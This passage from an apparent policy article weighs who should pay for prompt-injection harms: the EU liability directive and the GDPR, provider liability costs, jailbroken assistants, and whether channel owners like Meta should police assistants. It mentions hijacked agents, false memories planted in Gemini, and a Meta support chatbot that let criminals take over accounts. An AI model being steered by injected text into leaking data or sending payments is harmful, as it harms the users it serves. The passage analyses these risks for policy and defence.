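But the directive covers mainly death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data. It largely excludes the typical harms of prompt injection, such as a leaked email or a fraudulent payment. It may not cover a false answer either, because it does not treat information as a product. The GDPR is more useful for leaks. It requires companies to protect personal data with appropriate security, notify regulators of most breaches within 72 hours and compensate people for damage caused by violations.

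Providers can reasonably object that nobody knows how to prevent every prompt injection. If the law made them pay for all the consequences, they might withdraw useful tools or end free access. If one user in 10,000 lost $1,000 each year, compensation would cost 10 cents per user, which a provider could afford on annual ad revenue of somewhat less than $1 per user. If one user in 1,000 lost that much, compensation would cost $1 per user, more than the ad revenue.

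Liability also works badly where the user is the attacker. Someone who jailbreaks an assistant and follows its dangerous instructions should not normally collect damages, though a person the jailbreaker hurts has a better claim. With a self-hosted agent, the developers may be volunteers who gave away the software and don't control how its owner sets it up.

A narrower rule would make providers liable only for failing to use known precautions. A provider could be liable if its assistant sent money without a confirmation enforced by software, but not for an attack nobody had seen before. Providers could still afford to offer free assistants, but courts or regulators would have to update the list of precautions as attacks change, and providers might do no more than the list requires.

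### The case for leaving it to channel owners

A channel owner can protect people from many providers at once. Meta can verify the business behind each assistant, limit how fast it sends messages and disconnect one that a criminal has taken over, without waiting for a court. Small providers may lack a security team, and users cannot be expected to research each one. App stores already do this by reviewing software before offering it.

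The WhatsApp case is the main objection, because an owner that runs its own assistant gains by excluding others, and outsiders cannot easily check a reason such as system strain. Meta also has not shown that its own assistants deserve an exemption. Its support chatbot let criminals take over thousands of Instagram accounts, and its Muse assistant exposed shared conversations.

Channel owners also see too little. Meta can see a flood of messages from a hijacked agent, but not a false memory that Gemini stored on Google's servers. If OpenAI leaked its copy of a WhatsApp conversation, Meta could do nothing about it. An ordinary phone call has no single channel owner, since several phone companies may carry it and any of them may fail to sign it.

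Regulators could let channel owners keep the power to exclude assistants but make it harder to misuse. The owner would publish its security requirements, apply them to its own assistant and give a reason for each removal. It could suspend an assistant immediately in an emergency, and an outside reviewer would check the evidence within days. Even a few days would be a long wait for a small company that depends on WhatsApp for most of its users, and the reviewer would need confidential details of the attack. But the review would be faster than the regulators have been. CADE's investigators took about seven weeks after receiving a complaint to issue their first order, and the Commission took six months from opening its investigation.
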